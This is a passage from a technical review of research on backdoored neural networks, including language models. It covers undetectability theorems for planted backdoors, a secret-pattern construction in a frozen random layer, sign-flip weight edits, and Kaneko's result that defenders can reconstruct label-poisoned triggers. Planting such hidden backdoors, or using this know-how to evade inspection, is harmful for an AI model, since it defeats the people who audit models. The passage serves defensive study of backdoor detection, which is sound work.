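The hardness assumption also needs a correction. Choudhary and colleagues assume that detection is hard whenever θ is far below k√(log d / t), for any k up to √d. Their experiments use k = √d, which makes this limit √(d log d / t). That is higher than √(d/t), the threshold for detection from the largest eigenvalue, by a factor of about three when d = 10,000. In a wide enough layer, θ could therefore satisfy the assumption and still be detectable from the largest eigenvalue. Requiring θ to be far below √(d/t) as well would fix this.

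Choudhary and colleagues tried three existing detectors, Neural Cleanse, FeatureRE and UNICORN, and found a mean advantage of 0.12. With ten networks of each kind per combination, two identical groups could easily differ by that much by chance. All three detectors search for a trigger, so the result does not show how a statistical test of the weights would perform. Fine-tuning on 1% of the training data did not reliably disable the backdoor. It cut the trigger's success rate from 60.8% to 21.9% for ResNet-18 on traffic signs, but left it at 99% or more for the ConvNet and the vision transformer on photographs.

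Eggen and colleagues avoid the artificial noise but do not prove that their backdoor is undetectable. They increase the variance of a trained layer in a direction that already separates two classes, then merge that layer into the output layer. Every trained classifier contains such directions, so they conjecture that no practical test can distinguish a strengthened direction from one that training produced. They report high success rates on ResNet-18 and a vision transformer, with negligible loss of accuracy. None of the five defences they tried removed the backdoor without making the model unusable.

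Their direction is easier to find than the one in sparse PCA. There are astronomically many sparse directions, but ten classes form only 45 pairs, and an inspector with labelled images can estimate the direction that separates each pair. High variance along one of those directions would prove little, however, because honest training also produces it. The inspector would need to know how much variance is normal, and that distribution is unknown.

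### A frozen random first layer

The strongest theorem, published by Bogdanov and colleagues in July 2026, does not limit the inspector's computing time. It covers networks whose first layer multiplies n inputs by an m by n matrix of independent normal weights, with m much smaller than n. The trainer freezes this layer and trains the rest. Up to logarithmic factors, the total variation distance between honest and backdoored networks is at most of order

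√(m/n)

The inputs must be whole numbers from a limited range, and the later layers must neither shrink nor stretch differences between their inputs too much.

This backdoor is a secret pattern z of +1s and −1s that the first layer maps almost to zero. Adding z to any input changes every entry but barely changes the network's output, so the backdoor does not force a chosen answer. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that, if certain lattice problems are hard, nobody without z can quickly find two inputs whose outputs are nearly as close.

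Every test fails because honestly trained networks contain such patterns too. There are 2^n possible patterns, and a random first layer maps some of them almost to zero by chance. The dishonest trainer's network differs only in that the trainer knows one that its first layer maps almost to zero. An inspector with unlimited time could find such a pattern, but would also find one in an honestly trained network.

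The two distributions differ slightly, because honest networks vary in how many such patterns they have, and the dishonest procedure favours networks with more. A simple test using the squared norm of the first layer's weights detects part of the difference. In an honest network, each row has n independent weights whose squares average 1, so the sum of the squares averages n. Forcing the row to give nearly zero on z removes one degree of freedom, which lowers that average to about n − 1. Over m rows, the squared norm falls by about m, compared with a standard deviation of √(2mn). Bogdanov and colleagues prove that this test has an advantage of order √(m/n), so no other test can do much better.

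They tried the method on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, with m = 256 and n = 784. They left the total variation distance for this case to future work, but the squared norm gives a lower limit on it. An honest layer's squared norm would average 200,704 with a standard deviation of about 634, and the backdoor would lower it by up to 256, or 0.40 standard deviations. That gives an advantage of about 0.16 and an AUC of 0.61, so the inspector does somewhat better than guessing. If the same trainer supplied 100 independent backdoored networks, their average squared norm would be about four standard deviations too low, which would be easy to detect.

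The theorem also guarantees only a very small advantage from knowing the secret at this size. That advantage grows like 2^(n/m) divided by √(nm) and other factors, and here 2^(n/m) is about 8 while √(nm) is about 448. The guarantee becomes useful only when the first layer has far more inputs than outputs.

In a separate test with n = 100 and m = 30, the planted pattern gave an output of length 3.3 × 10^−10, while the best of three search algorithms reached only 0.13. A layer of that size without a backdoor would almost never contain a pattern this good. Bogdanov and colleagues acknowledge that the statistical guarantee therefore no longer holds, but suggest that such a backdoor may still be computationally undetectable. Each row of the altered layer passed a standard test for normality, but this is weak evidence because the test checks the shape of the weights' histogram, while the backdoor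 depends on how the weights combine.

The trainer cheats only when drawing the first layer, so a customer could prevent this backdoor by supplying the random weights or insisting on a public source of randomness. Checking where the weights came from would then work, even though no test of the weights themselves can detect the backdoor.

### Changes to a finished network

None of these theorems covers someone who alters a few weights of a finished network. A sign flip shows why the timing matters. Suppose a trainer draws a layer of independent normal weights, reverses the sign of the weight largest in magnitude, freezes the layer and trains the rest of the network around it. Because the normal distribution is symmetric, the layer was equally likely to be drawn with that sign reversed. The flip therefore leaves the distribution over networks unchanged, so the total variation distance is zero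 and no test can detect the flip without the original draw.

If the trainer instead reverses the sign after training, the later layers have already adapted to the old sign. Honest training would rarely produce that combination of layers, so the change may be detectable, for example through the damage to the network's performance. Anyone with the weights can run the network, so a statistical guarantee has to cover its behaviour as well. If the statistical distance between backdoored and honest networks is ε, the average accuracy of the backdoored ones can be at most ε lower. The single bit flips that reduced language models to zero accuracy could not meet this standard, because an inspector could detect them with a few test questions.

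A less conspicuous edit, such as a backdoor in a few rows, might meet this standard, but proving it would require knowing the distribution of honestly trained networks. Nobody has proved that such edits must leave a detectable trace either, for the same reason. For language models, Eggen and colleagues cite a 2024 construction by Draguns and colleagues that writes cryptographic functions directly into the weights. No efficient inspector can find an input that triggers the backdoor, but the construction does not fully hide the backdoor's presence in the weights.

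### What poisoned labels can install

Most of the backdoors in the TrojAI programme came from poisoned training data, and Kaneko proves a result about such backdoors that favours the defender. In Kaneko's setting, the backdoor's trigger condition, the rule that sorts inputs into triggers and non-triggers, affects training only through the labels of the examples. Everything else in training, including the random starting weights, is independent of the rule.

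Suppose an attacker installs a backdoor by training on 10,000 labelled examples. A defender who has another 10,000 examples from the same source, labelled as triggers or non-triggers, can run the same training procedure to produce a second backdoored model that reacts to new triggers about as reliably as the first. The defender can then classify any input by checking whether this model reacts to it. So a defender can learn any rule that an attacker can install through labels, using the same number of examples, and poisoned labels can't install a rule that is too hard to learn.

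Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using lists of 16 numbers from 0 to 1023 as inputs. The easy rule checked whether the number in one secret position was at least 512. The hard rule multiplied all 16 numbers by secret coefficients, added the results and checked whether the sum's remainder after division by 1024 was at least 512. The table gives the range of accuracy across the four models after training with 10,000 triggers. Guessing scores 0.5.

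| Rule | Attacker's model, training inputs | Attacker's model, new inputs | Defender's model, new inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 0.90 to 0.94 | 0.86 to 0.94 | 0.85 to 0.93 |
| Secret weighted sum | 0.82 to 0.87 | 0.50 to 0.51 | 0.48 to 0.51 |

With the hard rule, the attacker's models memorised many of their training examples but learned nothing that worked on new ones. Kaneko notes that this rule is not hard in the cryptographic sense, because it uses only 16 numbers, but the kind of training that both sides used failed to learn it. For three published backdoors, based on sentence structure, writing style and patterns of word choice, the defender's accuracy was within two percentage points of the attacker's.

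Kaneko assumes the defender has the suspect model's weights, but the central proof never uses them. In the proof, the defender learns the rule from labelled triggers, which someone inspecting a stranger's model usually lacks. The theorem also covers only reconstructing the rule, not deciding whether a backdoor exists.

One experiment comes closer to the inspector's situation. The trigger was a set of one to ten text strings that all had to be present. The defender got labels by running an existing trigger search on the backdoored model and recording how the model reacted. With one or two strings, the defender needed no more examples than with perfect labels. With three to eight, the defender needed roughly three times as many, and with ten, most attempts failed even with 10,000 examples.

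Kaneko's theorem and the undetectability theorems are consistent because they apply to different attackers. Goldwasser and colleagues and Bogdanov and colleagues let the trainer choose random weights based on the secret, and Choudhary and colleagues let the attacker change the weights directly. Kaneko's theorem excludes both. An attacker who changes weights directly is not limited to rules that a network could learn from examples, so the resulting backdoor could in principle be harder to reconstruct than one planted by poisoning the training data.

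Khilar presents the recovery of trigger words from weight changes as an empirical example of Kaneko's claim. But the recovery used no labelled triggers, so it went beyond what Kaneko proved. That may be why a trainer who knew the score used for recovery could defeat the method without contradicting the theorem.
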